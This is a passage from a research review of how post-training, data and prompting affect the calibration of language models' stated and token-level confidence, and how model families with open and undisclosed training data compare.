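The pretraining results provide another, unintended check. Xia and colleagues list Dolma 1.7 as the pretraining data for every OLMo model, and they searched an existing index of it. According to Walsh and colleagues, however, OLMo 2 was pretrained on a different collection, OLMo 2 Mix 1124. Of its 3.90 trillion tokens, 3.71 trillion come from web pages in DCLM-Baseline, and less than 3% come from Dolma 1.7. Some web pages probably occur in both collections, but OLMo 2 may never have trained on many of the documents that the search returned. The influence formula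 gives a score for any text, whether or not the model was trained on it.

This mismatch weakens the pretraining ratios for both OLMo 2 models and the combined ratios of 0.78 and 1.42, but it doesn't affect the post-training ratios. Because of it, both models' scores came from one collection that neither had fully trained on, but their ratios differed, at 0.75 and 1.12. The data alone therefore can't explain the gap. It must come from the models' weights, the different answers and confidence scores they gave, or how the influence score behaves in models of different sizes.

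Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to superficial patterns, but a single 13B model can't establish this. OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B also differ considerably (1.22 and 1.72 on post-training data) despite their similar size. OLMo 2 13B differs from OLMo 2 7B in training as well as size. It was trained on 5.6 trillion tokens rather than 4.05 trillion, with a quarter of the learning rate during SFT and two additional rounds of RLVR. Running TracVC on several 13B models trained on the same data with different seeds and learning rates would help separate the effect of size from those of training.

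### How much the ratio can establish

BM25 misses relevant examples that use different words and retrieves irrelevant ones that share a few. The gradient score doesn't fully correct this, because it also depends on shared words. If the input and output embeddings are separate, a text's gradient with respect to the input embeddings is zero for every token that the text doesn't contain. Two texts that share no tokens would therefore score zero, even if they have similar meanings. The number of matching words may also differ systematically between the two kinds of example, so a ratio of 1 doesn't necessarily mean that content and confidence matter equally.

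The confidence prompt is the same for every question, and only the number after it varies, so the searches for confidence-related examples probably returned many of the same documents. The 4,817 questions therefore provide much less independent evidence about these examples than 4,817 distinct searches would.

It is also doubtful that the score is specific to the stated confidence. When Xia and colleagues left the number out of the completion and recalculated the scores, the combined ratios hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.75, from 1.42 to 1.41, and from 1.16 to 1.17. They take this as evidence of robustness, but it could equally mean that the ratio reflects the question, answer and prompt, and depends little on whether the model stated 0.6 or 0.95. Comparing the gradients for those two numbers after the same answer would isolate the examples that favor higher confidence.

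Gradient scores are noisy in general. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions, a related family of methods, performed poorly on large models across various tasks. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three influence methods, including gradient similarity, by retraining small GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the property under study. These results support averaging over many examples, as TracVC does, more than trusting any particular one.

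Xia and colleagues did not retrain a model to check their scores. A direct test would remove the highest-scoring confidence-related examples, repeat the training and measure whether stated confidence changed. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) ran this kind of test on OLMo 2 for a different behavior, compliance with harmful requests that come with distracting instructions. Removing the top-ranked preference pairs and retraining reduced that behavior by 63%.

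Scoring preference data by gradient takes a manageable amount of compute. In *GAW-PO* (2026), a study of preference training on OLMo 3 7B, gradient scores for about 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, and a full training run took about 40. TracVC's experiments took 642 GPU-hours, on somewhat older GPUs. Researchers could therefore score every preference pair without any word search and then retrain to check the result. Pretraining takes too much compute to repeat, but researchers can at least search the documents a model was trained on. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds exact word matches in the full training data of three OLMo models, including OLMo 2 32B.

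Even a validated ratio would not measure calibration. Xia and colleagues did not compare it with ECE, and a higher ratio need not mean a lower ECE. Steyvers and colleagues improved calibration by training on answers paired with suitable confidence scores. TracVC might classify such examples as confidence-related, so this training could lower the ratio. The ratio could also be high for a poorly calibrated model that relies on many documents about the right subject that all repeat the same mistake. Both 7B models had their highest combined ratios on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. In OLMo 2 7B, DPO and RLVR did not raise the ratio, although the ECE of its stated confidence fell over the same stages in the *BaseCal* measurements.

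### Predicting the effects of DPO from its data

Attribution starts with a trained model and traces its behavior back to individual training examples. One example always ranks as the most influential, even when thousands of others have the opposite effect. A different approach is to add up the effects of all the examples before training and predict what the model will learn.

Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, did this for the values that OLMo 3 7B Instruct expresses in its answers. They represented each value as a direction **v** in the model's internal activity. For every DPO pair, they took the difference in activity between the chosen and rejected answers and measured how far it points along that direction. Averaged over *N* pairs, the predicted push is

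$$s_v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\mathbf h(x_i,y_{c,i})-\mathbf h(x_i,y_{r,i})\bigr)\cdot\mathbf v,$$

where **h** is the activity for a prompt and an answer. If chosen answers consistently express a value more than rejected ones do, $s_v$ is high, and the value should gain importance during DPO.

The predicted ranking of changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the actual one, where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no relationship. But safety-related values had fallen during DPO, and most of the overall change came from the model's lower tendency to refuse requests. Sun and colleagues think their method probably detected this simpler trait, so they may have predicted one broad change from the dataset instead of many separate ones.

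Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, made a similar prediction using features from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to audit preference data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on OLMo 3's SFT and preference data, and compared how often groups of features appeared in chosen and rejected answers. These differences explained about 90% of the variance in how the features changed in the model's own answers after DPO. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 58%. The lower accuracy matters for calibration because a model should become less confident on some questions than on others.

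In the same study, Bhalla and colleagues also tested overconfident wording. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers to make sweeping, definitive claims. For about 5% of the preference prompts, they created new pairs with an overconfident chosen answer and a neutral rejected one. The model trained on this data adopted the overconfident style. The researchers also extracted a direction for overconfidence, much as Fein and colleagues did for hedging in reward models. Using this direction to counteract overconfidence during DPO substantially reduced it, so the direction captures at least part of the trait. A language model judged the style without checking whether the answers were correct, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

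Nobody appears to have combined these steps to predict a change in calibration. The direction would have to come from pairs of responses that give the same answer with different certainty, and the pairs would have to include both right and wrong answers. Otherwise, the direction could capture correctness or refusal instead of confidence. The direction for overconfident prose may not apply to numerical confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence scores to a small set of components in the middle and late layers, which offer a more specific target.

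Confidence is also a single trait, so researchers can't test the prediction by ranking hundreds of traits, as Sun and colleagues did with values. They would need to create several versions of the preference data, for example by varying the share of chosen answers that are hedged, and predict how the resulting models will rank in confidence before training them. At about 40 GPU-hours per run, ten versions would take roughly 400 GPU-hours.

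Correctly predicting average confidence would not be enough to predict ECE, because DPO can also change accuracy. The prediction would have to cover both confidence and accuracy, and treat questions the model usually gets right separately from those it usually gets wrong.

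## Comparing model families with open and undisclosed data

When a model's post-training data are undisclosed, researchers can compare only the finished model with OLMo 2 or Tülu 3. Several such comparisons rank the model families differently depending on the test, the prompt and how confidence is measured. Few of them can separate the effect of the data from other differences between the developers.

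### Confidence fidelity in 16 models

Liu and colleagues measured confidence fidelity in 16 models on ten datasets, including factual, scientific and mathematical questions. They sorted each model's answers into ten bins by internal confidence and averaged fidelity over the bins, so having mostly confident answers does not raise a model's score. If a model words every answer with complete certainty, its fidelity on each answer equals its internal confidence in that answer, and it scores about 0.5 when its answers cover the whole range of internal confidence.

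The researchers ran each model with a plain prompt and with four different requests to express uncertainty. The last column of the table uses whichever prompt scored highest on each dataset, which slightly inflates every model's results.

| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-Mini (closed) | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.61 |
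| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.40 | 0.59 |

These are low scores. A model that hedged every answer halfway, whatever its internal confidence, would score 0.75:

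$$1-\int_0^1 |0.5-v|\,dv = 0.75$$

Liu and colleagues conclude that closed models tend to have higher fidelity than open ones. The averages support this only for Gemini, if at all. On HaluEval, where models judge whether a proposed answer contains a hallucination, Gemini scored 0.00 with every prompt. That score would require its wording and its internal confidence to be at opposite extremes on every question, so a measurement fault seems more likely. Without HaluEval, Gemini's average rises to 0.67, the highest of the 16 models, and GPT-4o-Mini's rises to 0.57, still below that of every Qwen, Llama and OLMo 2 chat model. Liu and colleagues also estimated internal confidence by beam search, which commercial interfaces don't normally offer, so the closed models' figures may come from a different kind of sample.

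The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model family. With the plain prompt, OLMo 2 7B had the lowest fidelity in the study. When asked to hedge precisely, OLMo 2 7B averaged 0.46 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.57. When asked to convey their confidence "as a human would", both averaged 0.56.

### Rankings that change with the test

Tan and colleagues compared the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on five question sets, using four measures of confidence. The measures were token probability, stated confidence, semantic entropy and the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The table gives some of the ECE values.

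| Test and reading | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, token probability | 0.173 | 0.212 | 0.341 |
| TriviaQA, probability of "True" | 0.248 | 0.206 | 0.211 |
| TriviaQA, stated confidence | 0.177 | 0.205 | 0.289 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.244 | 0.191 | 0.358 |
| MMLU, token probability | 0.107 | 0.247 | 0.257 |
| MMLU, stated confidence | 0.201 | 0.153 | 0.197 |
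| SQuAD, token probability | 0.526 | 0.446 | 0.601 |

Llama is the best calibrated of the three models on TriviaQA when confidence is measured by token probability, but the worst when it is measured by the probability of "True". OLMo 2, the open-data model, had the lowest ECE in 16 of the 20 combinations of test and confidence measure, Llama in three and Qwen in one. Two of Llama's three were token probability on TriviaQA and on MMLU, which are very common ways to measure calibration. A study that used only those two would have ranked Llama first instead of OLMo 2.

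### Chat format and a model's own answers

Some of the overconfidence in these comparisons comes from the chat format rather than the weights. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models on MMLU, running the post-trained versions both in the chat format and with the plain prompt used for the base models. The ECE columns below use the probabilities of the answer letters, and the last column comes from a separate test of stated confidence.

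| Model | Base, ECE | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Accuracy in chat format | Extra ECE when the answer is the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 69.1% | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 79.3% | 0.020 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 73.0% | 0.193 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 83.2% | 0.347 |
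| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 58.1% | 0.121 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 74.5% | 0.315 |

On average, post-training raised ECE by 0.131 with the plain prompt, and the chat format added another 0.027. But the chat format accounted for about half of the total increase in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none in Qwen3 4B.

In the separate test, the researchers showed a model a question with one of its four options given as the answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared in either the model's own turn or the user's. On average, models stated a confidence 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in their own turn. On a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was equivalent to 27 points. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 had the same bias, with a difference of 11 percentage points, or 22 on the verbal scale.

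Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They put all four options in the model's turn, including those it would not have chosen, so the effect depends on who appears to have given the answer. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" and "the answer"), which may account for some of the effect.

Ownership bias complicates comparisons between families because its size varies widely. It raised the ECE of stated confidence by 0.347 for Qwen3 30B and by 0.020 for Llama 3.1 70B, so changing only where the answer is placed can change the gap between these two models by about 0.33. None of the six models has public post-training data. Repeating the test on the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 checkpoints would show at which stage the bias appears.

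### Long scientific answers

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 open-weight models. In a first experiment, they measured confidence by the probability of a single answer letter. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, whatever the question, which the paper calls polarization. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception.

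Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were polarized, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept some probability on several options and were about as well calibrated as the base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this split, but they can't test this because the developers haven't disclosed the details.

Mistral has models in both groups, so the division by developer is imperfect. The Amazon experiments with Qwen3 also conflict with this division, because the final answer token had a probability close to 1 in nearly all attempts. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so whether a model is polarized probably depends on these as well as on its training.

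A second experiment used free-form reasoning, which averaged 286 tokens on the easiest dataset and 2,403 on the hardest. The researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and measured confidence as the share that reached the same conclusion. This sampled confidence was well calibrated across model families and datasets. Stated confidence and the probability of "True" had little relation to accuracy in most models.

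The calibration plots are the best evidence for this result. The paper also reports the correlation between each bin's confidence and its accuracy, but this correlation would be perfect even for a model whose accuracy was always half its confidence.

If sampled confidence is similarly calibrated in every family, developers' post-training may differ mainly in how it changes single-token probabilities and stated confidence. The models may still vary their answers appropriately from one attempt to the next. This conclusion applies only to questions with a short, checkable final answer.

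### Closed models and repeated runs

*Confidence Bench* (2026), by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, is the most direct comparison of closed models. It tests the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-option questions, which the researchers wrote and kept private. A quarter of the questions are about facts that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The others cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation and recall of single words from well-known books.

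A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models had worse scores. For six of the 15, the table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
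| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The best and worst models were both close to the newest their developers offered at the time, and two Google models differ by 0.26 in both Brier score and ECE. A single figure for "closed models" or for one developer would therefore mean little. GPT-5's Brier score also ranged from 0.117 to 0.141 across three reasoning-effort settings of the same underlying model.

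Small differences at the top of the table are not reliable. With 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. This value is somewhat lower when the answers cluster in a few bins, as they do here.

A developer's copyright policy can also affect the scores. The benchmark counts a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, while a wrong answer at 90% confidence scores 0.81. A model that refuses for legal reasons therefore avoids some penalties for overconfidence. Some models often refused to quote single words from copyrighted books, and GPT-5 Nano refused to answer 18.7% of all questions. The benchmark included no open models, so it can't show whether closed models are better calibrated than open ones.

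There is little evidence on consistency across families. As a rough indication, GPT-5's accuracy in the runs by ffrench-Constant and colleagues had a standard deviation across runs of 0.5 percentage points at high reasoning effort and 1.7 points at low effort. But a model can keep the same accuracy while changing many individual answers.

Rewording the instructions has also had a small effect on average calibration. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested models on MMLU with five versions of the instructions. For one model each from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Yi 1.5 and Llama 3 families, the standard deviation of ECE was between 0.4 and 0.6 points. None of these studies ranks families by how often their models keep the same answer when a user rewords the question itself.

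### What else differs between families

Accuracy affects ECE even when confidence doesn't change. Suppose two models always report 100% confidence, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.20 and 0.40. Users can't use either model's confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the first model's lower ECE comes entirely from its higher accuracy.

In the chat format, the ECE of two Gemma 3 models on MMLU nearly equaled their error rates. The 4B model had an error rate of 0.419 and an ECE of 0.421, and the 27B model had an error rate of 0.255 and an ECE of 0.245. Both models must have been almost certain of nearly every answer, so the 27B model's lower ECE reflects its higher accuracy and is almost no evidence that it was better at judging which of its answers were right.

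In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models from five families with four styles of prompt. The expected calibration error (ECE) of both token probabilities and stated confidence generally fell as accuracy rose. They also trained small separate models to predict whether an answer was correct, and the ECE of these models varied much less.

A fair comparison should therefore report accuracy, average confidence and AUROC along with ECE. Comparing models with similar accuracy also helps, because accuracy then can't explain a gap in ECE. In the results for closed models, GPT-5 at low effort and Claude Opus 4.5 were both right about 75% of the time, but their ECEs were 0.078 and 0.141. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had twice the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4 at nearly the same accuracy.

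If two models differ in overall accuracy, researchers can choose harder questions for the stronger one until the two are equally accurate. They should judge difficulty by how a separate group of models performs, because selecting questions by the compared models' own answers can bias the calibration results. For example, if they kept only the questions that both models answered correctly, neither model could appear overconfident.

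Pretraining also matters, because base models differ in calibration before any post-training. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.4% for the Gemma 3 12B base model, 7.0% for Qwen2.5 7B and 9.5% for Llama 3 8B.

Model size can affect calibration as much as model family. In the chat format, the two Qwen3 models differ by 0.10 in ECE on MMLU, and Qwen3 4B differs from Llama 3.1 8B by 0.075. Part of the size effect is again due to accuracy.

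The training objective differs too, so researchers should compare models at the same stage of training where they can. They should also test both models with and without the chat format, and with several versions of the prompt that asks for confidence.

### Two assistants from one base model

Tülu 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are the strongest available comparison of an open post-training recipe with a largely undisclosed one. The Allen Institute and Meta both started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so pretraining, size and architecture are the same. Any difference between the two models must come from post-training or from how researchers run them.

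Liu and colleagues found that Tülu 3 was often less likely than Llama 3.1 to express uncertainty, even when the prompt asked for it. They suggest that the post-training procedure and data mixture are responsible. The 8B Tülu model's fidelity was 0.14 lower than Llama's with the plain prompt and 0.05 lower with the best prompts. Three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, SciQ and ARC-Challenge) account for about 70% of the gap with the plain prompt and nearly 90% of the gap with the best prompts. On HaluEval and the MATH problems, Tülu 3 matched or beat Llama with both kinds of prompt. The difference therefore seems to come more from how Tülu 3 answers multiple-choice questions than from a general tendency not to hedge.

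With the best prompts, Tülu's fidelity was 0.52 after SFT, 0.53 after DPO and 0.55 after RLVR, compared with 0.60 for Llama. The gap was already there after SFT and shrank slightly by the end, so RLVR can't have created it.

A model can have a higher fidelity score even when its wording follows its internal confidence less closely. Liu and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets. It was 0.65 for the Llama 3.1 base model, 0.40 for Tülu 3 after SFT, −0.08 after DPO and 0.14 for the final model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was −0.09. Both developers' post-training nearly eliminated the correlation seen in the base model, even though both assistants have higher fidelity than the base model with the best prompts.

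There is less evidence on calibration for this pair. Luo and colleagues measured an ECE on MMLU of 20.0% for Tülu 3 8B and 17.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the Instruct model comes from the older Llama 3 base model. The 2.2-point difference is also no larger than two training runs on identical data can produce.

The paper's other results suggest that the last post-training stage matters more than which group's data it used. On MedMCQA, ECE for Tülu 3 8B was 14.9% after SFT, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after RLVR. Among models that other groups built from Llama 3 8B, one trained on self-generated instructions had an ECE of 17.0%, and one trained with repeated rounds of DPO had 23.3%. A third had 16.2%, but the paper labels it as SFT in one place and as SFT followed by IPO, a variant of DPO, in another. If the second label is right, preference training doesn't always raise ECE above 20%.

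The comparison between Tülu 3 and Llama still mixes several possible causes. The two recipes differ in the content and amount of data, the number of training rounds, the objectives and the learning rates. The finished assistants also differ in chat format and default instructions, and each comes from a single final training run. Meta has outlined its procedure but has not released the data, so nobody outside the company can retrain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one part changed, as researchers can with Tülu 3.

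### Subtracting the base model

When two families have different base models, a difference-in-differences comparison can remove the calibration gap that existed before post-training. It works best when the measure is overconfidence, meaning average confidence minus accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is less suitable because it treats underconfidence and overconfidence alike.

| Invented example | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
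|---|---|---|---|
| Open-data family, base | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Open-data family, post-trained | 68% | 80% | 12 points |
| Undisclosed family, base | 66% | 74% | 8 points |
| Undisclosed family, post-trained | 72% | 95% | 23 points |

The finished models differ by 11 points, but the base models already differed by 6. Post-training added 10 points in the open-data family and 15 in the other:

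$$(23-8)-(12-2)=5$$

At most 5 of the 11 points are therefore due to differences in post-training, assuming the same post-training would have affected both base models equally. This assumption is often wrong. For example, SFT on OpenHermes harmed Gemma's calibration far more than Mistral's. Confidence also can't exceed 100%, so a model already near that limit can't become much more overconfident.

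Researchers can test the assumption by post-training the second family's base model with the open recipe. If the result is 70% accurate and 91% confident (again, invented figures), its overconfidence is 21 points, an increase of 13. Of the 5 points, 3 then come from how this base model responds to post-training and only 2 from the difference between the recipes. Those 2 points could easily be random variation between seeds, and they still combine the effects of the data with those of the objective and settings.

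Tan and colleagues provide real figures for a similar calculation. They used base models to score the assistants' own answers, so accuracy is identical for each base model and its assistant. On TriviaQA, the base models' scores had an ECE of 0.031 for Llama, 0.027 for OLMo 2 and 0.112 for Qwen. Subtracting these from the assistants' token-probability ECE leaves 0.142 for Llama, 0.185 for OLMo 2 and 0.229 for Qwen.

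Subtracting the base models' scores shrinks Qwen's disadvantage against Llama from 0.168 to 0.087, so about half of it was already present before post-training. OLMo 2's disadvantage hardly changes, from 0.040 to 0.044, so on this test it seems to come from post-training, though these figures can't separate the effect of the data from that of the rest of the recipe. The subtraction is exact only if all the models are overconfident throughout.

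### Measuring closed models

Researchers can ask any closed model to state its confidence. They can also sample repeated answers, reword questions to test consistency, and compare how answers are worded with how much they agree. Sampling ten answers per question takes ten times as many queries as asking once. Some developers also provide token probabilities. When Liu and colleagues ran their tests, these were available for GPT-4o-Mini but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

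For a closed model, outsiders can't measure the base model's calibration, test intermediate checkpoints, read hidden states or search the training data. This rules out a difference-in-differences comparison and Tan and colleagues' method of recovering the base model's confidence from an assistant's hidden states. The developer may also change the model without notice or add instructions that users don't see, so a comparison should record the exact model version and the date of testing.

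Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), a method by Luo and colleagues, partly makes up for the missing base model by using another developer's. It needs the closed model's probabilities for the answer options, but no correct answers:

1. The closed model and an open base model both answer the same multiple-choice questions.
2. The method keeps only the questions on which they choose the same option.
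3. It finds the single temperature τ that brings the closed model's probabilities on those questions closest to the base model's.
4. It applies this temperature to all of the closed model's answers.

If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's distribution over the options and *z* is the closed model's vector of log-probabilities, the third step minimizes

$$\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{agreed}}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z(x)/\tau)\bigr).$$

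The method leaves out questions on which the two models disagree, because the base model's confidence is in a different answer. Suppose the base model gives option C 80% and option B 5%, and the closed model chooses B. Matching the base model's probabilities would mean lowering the closed model's confidence in B as far as possible, although B may well be right. Including many such questions makes τ too high and the closed model underconfident.

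On MedMCQA, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0% with Gemma 3 12B as the reference model, 7.8% with Qwen2.5 7B, and 8.0% with Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o's final ECE was lower when the reference model was better calibrated. The ECE of DeepSeek-V3, a very large model that the researchers also accessed remotely, fell from 20.5% to between 6.7% and 7.1%.

Matching a much stronger model's confidence to that of a well-calibrated base model can leave the stronger model underconfident on questions where the two agree. If the base model is 60% confident in an answer and the stronger model chooses the same answer, that answer is probably right more than 60% of the time.

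DACA also can't show how well calibrated GPT-4o's base model was, so it can't measure how much OpenAI's post-training harmed calibration. Researchers could apply it to several closed models, using the same reference model and questions, and compare the temperatures each needs. A higher temperature would mean a model's probabilities are sharper relative to the reference, but the cause could be its pretraining, post-training data or objective.
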